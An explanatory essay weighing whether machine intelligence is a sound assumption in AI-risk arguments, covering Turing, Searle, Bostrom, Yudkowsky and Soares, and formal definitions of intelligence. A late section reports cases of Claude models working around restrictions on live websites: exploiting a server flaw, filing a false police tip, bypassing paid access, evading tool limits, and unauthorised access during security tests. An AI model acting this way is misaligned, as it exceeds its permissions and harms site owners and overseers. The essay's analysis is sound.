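# Whether machine thought is a sound core assumption in debates about AI risk

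## What do arguments about AI risk assume about machines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems or writing software. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that machines much better at this than people could escape human control, and that human extinction could follow. Their arguments assume that people can build a machine at least as intelligent as themselves. Some critics say this assumption is false, while others say it may be true but that its defenders have never justified it, since nobody has a settled account of what intelligence is or how brains produce it. People often frame the dispute as the old question "Can machines think?", which conflates at least four different claims.

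Much of the current argument concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. They then usually train it further on tasks and on feedback about its answers. The model gains its abilities through this training, without a programmer specifying them. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools. Software carries out the actions that the model outputs, such as running code or opening a web page, and returns the results to it as new input, repeating this cycle until the task ends.

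### The argument in steps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the case for existential risk ("x-risk") in order to pick holes in it. Her version has three conditional steps, and the building of the machines sits inside an "if". Pulled out as a step of its own, it makes four:

1. People build superhuman AI systems, by which Grace means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.
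2. Any such system is likely to be goal-directed, in the sense that it steers towards some outcome. Goal-directed systems are worth money, and training may produce them even where nobody intended it. A system with some inconsistent aims may also come under pressure to make them consistent.
3. The outcomes these systems steer towards are likely to be about as bad, for people, as an empty universe. Nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful system a specific goal, and most goals supply a reason to take control of everything useful.
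4. People cannot stop them. The systems destroy humanity quickly, with new technology or superior strategy, or they gather wealth and power until the future is theirs to decide.

Grace lists reasons for each of the last three steps but none for the first, because in her outline it is only a condition. Step 4 relies on machine intelligence again, since people lose power to the machines because the machines are "far more intelligent". Step 1 supposes only that they are "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", which is a much weaker claim. Grace's outline addresses this gap by supposing either that machines become exceptionally intelligent, perhaps by improving themselves, or that minds only mildly beyond our own can reach some highly destructive ideas. How far machines must surpass people for the argument to work therefore depends on how hard it is to do enormous damage, which depends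 on the world as much as on the machines.

Many critics do not dispute step 1. In most of her objections, Grace grants that there will be superhuman machines and disputes the rest of the argument. She imagines an economy full of capable systems, one of which works to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It plans and forecasts as a person in that job would, and has no tendency to seize the universe to increase Walmart's profits. If she is right, the argument fails at step 2 or 3 even if step 1 is true, so proving that machines can outthink people would not show that they are dangerous.

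A proof that machines cannot outthink people would not be enough to show that humanity is safe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive AI into "survival stories". In one of these, a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a reply to critics, they add that relatively weak systems that led to extinction over hundreds of years would not count as a plateau, since they were evidently powerful enough. AI that never reached human intelligence might therefore still be able to destroy humanity. But that limit would remove the standard argument's explanation of why people lose, and anyone who still saw a danger would need another one.

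### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

The mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. He argued that if ordinary usage fixes what "machine" and "think" mean, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

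Turing's swap replaces a question about what goes on inside a machine with one about its capability, meaning what it can reliably get done. He recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the game badly, because its thinking was unlike a man's. He called this objection a very strong one, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. On his view, then, success in the game is good evidence of thinking, even though failure proves little.

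Turing also kept apart several things that later writers merged. He asked whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the imitation game, and said he was not asking about the computers of 1950. Separately, he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He called the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

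Turing was optimistic about imaginable computers because of their universality. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between definite, separate states. That result is solid, but it applies to brains only if a brain is such a machine or if one can approximate it closely enough, and Turing himself remarked that, strictly speaking, everything moves continuously. Much of the later criticism questions whether brains meet either condition.

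In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

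Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so by definition it surpasses them at designing machines. The open question is whether anyone can build one. Good expected it to need a great many parts working in parallel, and he thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his timing but not against his inference from the definition. Good wrote largely in hope, and he thought the survival of man depended on building such a machine early.

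Most people now meet the assumption as part of a warning, in the form Nick Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues in the preface that people dominate the planet because a modest advantage in general intelligence compounded over generations into language, technology and complex societies. If people build machine brains that surpass human brains in general intelligence, those machines could become very powerful, and humanity's fate would depend on them much as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Unlike Good, Bostrom gives no date in this statement, and he presents the assumption explicitly as a condition.

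*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a sceptical 2016 talk on the website Idle Words, lists the premises that Bostrom's argument needs. The first is that thinking minds exist. This is a better proof of concept than it looks, because if brains are physical objects, some arrangement of matter already does what people do. But it does not follow that a digital computer can do the same, let alone that anyone knows how to make one that does.

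Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic notice, makes clear that the thesis is slightly narrower than the title and concerns superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. AI Frontiers (2025) summarises it as the claim that people lose control by default. The argument does not depend on malice, and in an interview discussed in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares humanity to ants whose heap stands where somebody wants to build a skyscraper.

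*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to the book, disclaims any complex theory of intelligence. It says that at some point AI will probably achieve whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and that at some point it will surpass humans. It uses "superhuman" for AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. It reserves "superintelligent" for systems with which neither individuals nor groups of people could compete in any domain that matters, and it holds that AI could cause human extinction without reaching that level.

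Without a theory, there is no proposed mechanism for a critic to refute, but "whatever it is" also gives no way to tell how much of it a given machine has. Confidence in "at some point" has to rest mainly on the existence of human brains and the direction of progress. Not every reviewer raises this problem. Lawfare's reviewer calls the central thesis unproven on other grounds: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

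### Four claims under one name

Across these seventy-five years "machines can think" has stood for four claims:

- the possibility claim, that some machine could in principle match or exceed human intelligence;
- the reachability claim, that people can build such a machine with methods they have or could find;
- the nearness claim, that such a machine exists already or will within a few decades;
- the mind claim, that such a machine would think or understand in the sense in which a person does.

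If the machine is near, then it is reachable, and if it is reachable, then it is possible. The reverse implications do not hold. A sound argument that the machine is impossible would therefore refute all three claims, while a sound argument that it is not near might not affect the other two. The claim about the machine's mind is separate, because it concerns what the machine would be like and not whether anyone will have it.

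David Deutsch, the physicist who set out the first formal model of a quantum computer, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible but not near. AGI is a machine with roughly the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that it "must be possible" because a computer can in principle emulate whatever the laws of physics require physical objects to do. But in December 2025 he told The Spectator Australia (2025) that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving it and that existing language models were not the way to get there. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the published summary of a talk he gave at Cambridge, likewise describes AGI as inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. It also reports him saying that AGIs are people, so he accepts the mind claim too.

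Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that superintelligence is impossible, at least for computers, because the mind is a kind of system that no computer can model well enough to reproduce. The investor Martin Casado may hold a similar view. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira interprets him as doubting that superintelligence is possible in our universe, because simulating even pieces of the universe takes so much computation. Shapira is a critic of Casado and says he hopes he has the view right. If he does, the argument seems too strong, because human engineers use shortcuts instead of simulating the universe, and a machine that was better at those shortcuts would already be superhuman.

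Reachability, the assumption that people can build AGI by some method, is easy to confuse with the claim that one particular method will work. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AGI is possible in principle but denies that making language models larger will ever lead to it. Someone who holds that view can still expect somebody to find another method next year. Rejecting reachability requires a further argument that every method available to humans fails, and few critics attempt one.

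The mind claim neither implies the others nor follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on it. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and guess that a superintelligence would not need subjective experience. Their standard example, in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, is Deep Blue, which surpassed the best grandmasters at chess without being conscious. Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Cappelen can hold this while leaving open the possibility of a technical plateau, since a machine may have beliefs without being more intelligent than any human.

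Davies (2026), in *We Can't Prove Humans Think, So Why Need Proof AI Thinks?*, merges claims about machine thought with claims about machine experience. He writes that there is no evidence that AI does think or one day could, which sounds like a denial that machine thought is possible. But he argues for this on the grounds that no chain of statements in the language of mathematics or physics leads to an experience such as seeing red. If that argument succeeds, it counts against machine experience but not against a machine's ability to outplan a government. Davies adds that anyone who believes in machine thought should be able to point to the lines of the program that constitute it. This test does not suit a trained neural network, because the lines that programmers write describe the training and the arithmetic, while the network's abilities depend on weights that nobody wrote. In 1950, Turing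 had already allowed for machines whose own builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

Of the four, the standard argument needs reachability, and therefore possibility. Nearness determines how urgent the matter is. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they say timing is hard to predict, as it was for the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned of nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said when the first would be ready. They note that in 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI in 2049. A year later the forecast was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. Revisions that large show that the forecasters knew little, so the latest figure may also be wrong. It may even be too early, as Good's forecast was.

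The main objections to machine intelligence fall on different claims, and each would leave something standing even if it succeeded completely.

| Objection | Claim it attacks | What would survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not one ability that a machine could have far more of | Possibility, as regards superintelligence | Machines that beat people at many separate tasks |
| Brains do something that no computer can compute | Possibility, for digital computers | Machines that work on other physical principles |
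| The mind is too complex to model, or needs a living body (Landgrebe and Smith) | Possibility, for computers | Narrower systems, some of them perhaps dangerous |
| Human-level intelligence is too hard to learn from data | Reachability, by that method | Possibility, and other methods of building |
| Machines cannot produce ideas that were not in their data (Deutsch) | Reachability by present methods, and so nearness | Possibility, and reachability by new methods |
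| Language models do not understand anything | Mind | All three other claims |
| The field overestimates its progress | Nearness | Possibility and reachability |

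## Does a machine have to think to be dangerous?

The standard reply to the objection that language models do not understand anything is that the argument about risk does not require them to. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers do not usually say that submarines swim, but this has no bearing on whether a submarine can sink a ship. Similarly, a chess program can beat an opponent whether or not it understands the game, because the result depends on the moves played.

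The reply covers two of Grace's four steps. The first (people build superhuman systems) and the fourth (people cannot stop them) concern only capability. The second and third concern goals, and people normally use the word "goal" when talking about creatures with minds, so the defender still has to show that the reply covers those steps too.

The reply also has a limit, because Deep Blue's skill at chess does not show that a machine could run a war or a research programme without understanding what it was doing. Someone might argue that broad competence depends on understanding, so a machine that could not understand could not be broadly competent. It therefore matters whether the best-known arguments against machine minds imply any limit on what machines can do.

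### Searle's room and Lerchner's mapmaker

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He reads English but knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses a rule book in English to choose which characters to write in response, going by their shapes alone. The rules are so good that when he passes his answers out, Chinese readers cannot tell them from a native speaker's.

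Searle in the room still understands no Chinese. Yet he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, since a computer also handles symbols by their form, not their meaning. He argued that if running the program does not make him understand Chinese, it cannot make a computer understand it either, and so symbols and rules (syntax) are not enough for meaning (semantics).

The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Its defenders say that Searle in the room acts as the processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can say that a second understanding would then be running on his brain without his knowledge. That sounds odd, but his being unaware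 of it does not disprove it. Others proposed giving the program cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only send in more symbols.

Philosophers have not settled whether machines can think, but the debate about AI risk can proceed without an answer. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules, and Searle stipulated that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. A correct answer about how to get past a bank's security could therefore help someone rob the bank, whether or not anything in the room understands Chinese. The stipulation is not evidence that anyone could build such a room. But Searle's argument, if sound, applies even to a machine that converses as well as a human, so it gives no reason to doubt that a machine could do so. Searle also accepted that machines can think. He held that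 brains are machines and that they think because of their physical powers, which a program alone does not supply.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues for a similar conclusion about consciousness. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but his paper carries a disclaimer that the conclusions are not his employer's (IBTimes UK, *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness*). He argues against computational functionalism, the hypothesis that experience arises from the abstract pattern of causes in a system, whatever the system is made of.

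Lerchner starts from the premise that physical processes are continuous, while computation needs a finite set of distinct symbols. The voltages in a chip, for example, vary smoothly, and engineers decided that one range counts as 0 and another as 1. Lerchner calls this division "alphabetization" and argues that only an active, experiencing agent, which he calls a mapmaker, can do it. On his view, computation is a description that somebody gives of a physical process, not a property of the process itself. Since the description requires somebody who already has experiences, it cannot produce experience. A program can therefore simulate consciousness by reproducing the behaviour that goes with it, but cannot instantiate it, much as a simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose.

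On this account, extra scale makes no difference. Lerchner thinks an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of, not because of its program. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) ties consciousness more closely to biology and thinks it is more likely a property of life than of computation.

At least five papers responding to Lerchner appeared within months, according to IBTimes UK, and several academics doubt that his theory of meaning supports his conclusion. One difficulty is that only the labels depend on people. A high voltage at one point in a chip lowers the voltage at the next whether or not anyone has called it a 1, and a functionalist can say that experience depends on that causal organisation, not on the labels. Another is that the mapmaker's carving-up is done by something in a human brain, which is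 a physical object, so Lerchner has to show that no computation could do the same job. If he assumes that having concepts requires having experiences, he has settled the question by definition.

Even if he is right, the current that closes a robot's gripper still closes it. He attributes a simulation's behaviour to what he calls vehicle causality, roughly the physical effects that hardware has regardless of what its states mean. He also allows for AGI without consciousness. InfoCom's *Η Google DeepMind απορρίπτει την πιθανότητα συνείδησης στην ΤΝ* (2026) reports his view that AGI would not necessarily have moral standing, because these systems are tools without sentience that keep getting better at complex tasks.

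Some of the press coverage confused the question of whether AI can have a mind with the question of whether AGI is possible. Spider's Web's *Świadomość AI to iluzja. Naukowiec Google'a podważa opowiastki bogoli* (2026), a Polish article, opens by crediting Lerchner with the thesis that AI models will probably never amount to AGI or superintelligence. It later reports that, in his view, even a hypothetical AGI need not feel anything. His argument supports only the later statement.

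A simulated strategist can do real harm, although the word "simulated" can make it sound harmless. A simulated storm gets nobody wet because it produces no water, but a strategist does damage with information, which a simulation can produce. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated chess player beats real people. A plan for emptying a bank account works equally well whether a conscious thief or an unconscious program produced it.

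### The charge of hyperanthropomorphism

Critics answer that people who worry about AI go beyond capability and use the language of minds when they discuss what machines will want, whom they will deceive and how they will resist being switched off. On a view that InfoCom reports alongside Lerchner's, human motives grow out of having a body that must eat and breathe. A program has no such needs, which raises the question of where its wish to survive would come from. AI companies use the language of minds too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly attributed some of its security incidents to "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology for believing what suits one's purposes.

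In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao uses "hyperanthropomorphic projection" to describe the mistake of attributing to AI "super" versions of traits that people see in themselves and understand badly, such as sentience, intentionality and general intelligence. He disputes the idea that AI is dangerous in some special way. He accepts that it poses ordinary dangers, such as killer drones and misread X-rays, but thinks ordinary engineering can manage them.

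Rao argues that the idea of superintelligence makes sense only if two conditions hold. First, there must be something it is like to be the machine, which is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's way of saying that it has experiences, as a bat presumably does and a brick does not. Second, the machine's experience must in some respect go beyond ours. Rao complains that people who worry about AI risk skip the first condition and argue only about the second. He says they take something countable, such as how many moves ahead a Go program looks, extend the trend, and call the result superintelligence. He objects that, by the same measure, a printed bus schedule thinks a thousand moves ahead.

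Rao does not rule out machine experience. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits, and he finds no good reason why its experience would have to disappear along the way. But he denies that systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have any experience. An infant gradually learns to tell itself from its surroundings because there is a world to learn from. The scraped internet, he argues, is a junk heap of text and images that is not about anything in the way that an infant's visual field is about the world. A robot with a body to look after might do better. If somebody trained one on rich enough experience and scaled it up far enough, there might be a coherent problem of aligning its aims with ours. He thinks getting there is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

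A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years, responds to this concession in a reply that a reader copied into the comments under Rao's essay. The commenter asks which of three things Rao believes about robots with bodies that could understand what is going on, make plans and invent technology: that nobody will ever build them, that they will not want to crush humanity, or that they could not do it if they wanted to. The commenter rejects all three, arguing that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved the problem of giving such machines the right aims, and that people will eventually be able to run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster and in many copies.

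The last of these answers assumes the possibility claim, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts it. But the reply does succeed against Rao, because if a body is necessary, it is one more thing for engineers to supply, and people already build robots. Rao offers no argument for his odds.

His first condition is even weaker. He holds that a trait like intelligence must belong to a subject with experiences, but he mostly asserts this, and he readily grants that a thermostat has a very simple intention. He is annoyed that people use one vague word for thermostats, imaginary machines that turn the world into paperclips, and inscrutable artificial gods. That complaint is reasonable, and the way to meet it is to define the word and then check whether the definition fits both thermostats and artificial gods.

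### Can behaviour alone define a goal?

Roughly, a system has a goal to the extent that it brings about the same outcome from many different starting points, and finds another route when something blocks the usual one. This definition does not require the system to have experiences. A thermostat barely qualifies, because it will heat a cold room with the window open or shut but does nothing useful if the boiler breaks. A chess program qualifies easily, but only within chess. Rao's bus schedule does not qualify, because it goes on listing the same times if workmen close a road. The word "goal" means the same thing in each case, but the systems differ in how many kinds of obstacle they can get round.

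Deception can also be described without assuming thought. Some orchids resemble female wasps closely enough that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. Biologists call this deception because the false signal exists because of its effect on the wasp, and they do not suppose that the orchid has intentions. Self-preservation does not require a fear of death or a body that must eat. A system cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so one that is good at getting round obstacles may also find a way to avoid being switched off.

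This way of arguing doesn't justify predicting that a machine will crave power because powerful people do, or that it will resent its makers. Rao's charge is fair against anyone who reasons like that. The argument also doesn't establish which goals a very capable machine would have. On that question, defenders appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

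The main problem with behavioural definitions is that any record of behaviour fits more than one goal. A thermostat could be keeping the room at 20 degrees or keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees, and on an ordinary day nobody can tell which. If someone holds a lit match under the sensor, the heating goes off while the room gets colder, which shows that the thermostat was regulating the sensor's temperature. Likewise, a language model that behaves well in every test might be steering towards what its developers want or towards whatever passes tests, and the argument about risk concerns situations that nobody has tried.

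In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI concedes that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so its researchers rely on evaluations and observations in narrower settings and have to ask how well the results carry over. Models sometimes recognise a test, which complicates this. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they could tell, but it found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative, but a model's behaviour in one setting was not enough to predict its behaviour in another.

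One remedy is to define misalignment by what happens inside the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a definition from Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, in which misalignment is "a latent property of a specific computation". Under this definition, the fault lies in what the model is computing and may not have shown in its behaviour so far. The definition doesn't depend on experience either, so a researcher could in principle find such a computation in a machine that feels nothing.

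Behaviour alone is enough to describe a system's goal, but predicting what the system will do in new conditions also requires facts about its mechanism, and describing those may well require psychological terms. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming says people will need to understand AI models in psychological and computational terms, and that doing so is not wild anthropomorphism. He also thinks confident verdicts on AI consciousness are dubious in both directions. The critics are right that mental terms keep recurring in the argument about risk, but they have not shown that using these terms implies that the system is conscious.

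### Claude on real websites

These arguments can be tested against real incidents. Anthropic's incident report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models connected to the web: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real sites, getting at data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit in a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

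The most detailed account concerns the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form. Claude filled it in, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

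According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, the instructions given to Anthropic's model forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything with destructive consequences, but did not expressly forbid submitting forms. The model's false tip about an unsolved murder was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police in October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

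Other cases involved more ingenuity. A Russian account, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), describes a university service for scientific computing that kept returning errors. Claude Mythos Preview examined the site, found a vulnerability that let it run commands on the server, and used it to run the calculation. In another case, a practice copy of a government form would not load, so the model went to the site hosting the real form and submitted that instead. In a third, a government agency charged for access to its data, but the model got an access token through a public page and queried the database directly.

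Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This is very close to the behavioural definition of a goal, in which a system that meets an obstacle finds another route to the same outcome. The Philadelphia tip fits less well, since nothing had blocked the task. The tip's content was false, but it is not a clear case of deception either. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports Anthropic's interpretation that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company also cautioned that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations.

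People could recognize the harm without assuming those motives. The police had a false statement about a real murder on file, and they would have had the same one if its source had understood every word. The responses did not require a theory of mind either. Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations and built detectors that blocked all the described cases in its tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

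Rao could argue that much of this supports his view. Somebody wrote loose instructions, somebody let a test run on live websites, and the remedies were filters and offline copies, which are ordinary engineering. That seems about right for the police tip. It fits the university server less well, because nobody had given the model a routine for breaking into that service. The model searched for a way in, which a car with faulty steering does not do.

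The report is weak evidence of coming catastrophe. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers those incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to four real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Even in those incidents, the models were doing a task that someone had set.

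The same goes for the workarounds Anthropic found when it monitored another model, Mythos 5.1, inside the company. They appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions and served the user's task, not an independent goal. Grace's third and fourth steps require systems that pursue bad outcomes of their own and that people cannot stop. In the October cases, somebody had asked for most of the outcomes, and the company stopped the behaviour once it noticed, though in Philadelphia that took more than two months. These are a company's findings about its own product, and they cover only what its searches found.

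Reporter.gr also quotes Anthropic's warning that the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful. That is plausible, since a system that gets round a broken form today might get round a better-defended obstacle later. The extent of the damage depends on how much more powerful machines can become, which can't be determined from incidents with present models, however many there are.

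## Is intelligence a single ability that a machine could have far more of?

People who warn about superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity, like height, so that a machine could have as much as a person and later far more. But intelligence may be more like fitness, which arguably isn't a quantity. A marathon runner and a weightlifter are fit in different ways, and there may be no answer to which of them is fitter. If intelligence is like this, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have a thousand times as much, and the possibility claim is hard to defend for superintelligence.

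### One number for every agent

The most ambitious attempt to put all minds on one scale comes from two computer scientists who later held senior research posts at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

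$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that are computable (a step-by-step mechanical procedure could work out the chances of each response) and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
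- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence. To get it, one multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and adds up the results.

An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in its description. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They want agents that follow this principle to do well on average under their measure.

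Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns a high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter think it would be beaten by a crude program that keeps a table of the rewards its actions have earned and usually repeats the best one. They do not know how well a human would score, and suggest it might be no better than some learning algorithms. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

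A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the "reference machine". Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be very large. Suppose one environment has a weight of 0.999, and it gives full reward for ever if the agent's first action is "left" and nothing for ever if it is "right". Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. More generally, for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some choice of weights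 brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But they also report that an attempt to identify the natural ones failed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments of at most 100 bits almost entirely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Anything like running a business presumably takes far more to describe, so success at it would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the weights depend. That leaves the informal definition, which ties intelligence to success in many environments but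 doesn't specify how to add up the successes.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the sum by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another online supplement to their book, develops this definition and argues that there is essentially one good way to score predictions.

Suppose the sky is blue on eight days out of ten and a machine has to say how strongly it expects blue. If its score is the probability it gave to what happened, it does best by exaggerating. Saying 100 per cent every day scores 0.8 on average, while the honest 80 per cent scores only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2; the supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term). Scoring the logarithm of the probability fixes this. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits and a perfect score is zero. Giving what happened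 a probability of 0.8 scores about -0.32, 0.5 scores -1, 0.2 scores about -2.32, and 0 scores minus infinity. The honest forecast now does better than an exaggerated one, since always saying 80 per cent averages about -0.72 bits and always saying 95 per cent averages about -0.92.

The logarithm also gives the same total score whether one asks a single large question or several small ones. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to the sky being blue and, if it is, 0.5 to the ground being dry. The probability of both is 0.4, and its logarithm, about -1.32, is the sum of the two separate scores. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no other rule that rewards honesty has this property.

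The logarithmic rule determines who did better on a given list of questions, but somebody still has to choose the list. Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.8 to the actual outcome of each weather question and 0.5 to that of each share-price question, while Ben does the reverse. On one question of each kind, they tie at -1.32. On three weather questions and one about shares, Ana scores -1.97 and Ben -3.32. If more of the questions are about shares than weather, Ben wins. The rule therefore has the same gap as Legg and Hutter's formula.

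Steering is even harder to score, because one has to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two generals in opposing armies, who may be equally skilled but want opposite things. Better predictors become more alike because there is only one reality to predict, but better steerers can still pursue different goals. They support this distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which implies, roughly, that anyone who pursues goals without waste acts as if they had a set of probabilities and a separate ranking of outcomes. An agent can use evidence to correct its probabilities, but the theorem gives it no basis for correcting its ranking.

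They do not claim that prediction or steering is a single thing inside a mind. The stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games, yet the two have almost nothing in common internally. On this view, "intelligence" is like "engine", a word that covers both rockets and hamster wheels because of what they do. Showing that no single part of the brain produces general intelligence therefore does not refute their view.

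### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a non-mathematical argument against what they call the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They point out that talk of an exponential "intelligence explosion" presupposes such a ranking, since otherwise a graph of the explosion would have no vertical axis.

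Suppose somebody lists every type of intellectual task, gives each a weight, and calculates that a machine's intelligence is 3.56. Somebody else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number. People tend to choose weights that favour people. Humans learn languages easily, but they find abstract logic hard and can hold only a few items in mind at once. Few lists of what matters in intelligence give much weight to storing a library's worth of information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, and deny only that it can be turned into a number without arbitrary choices.

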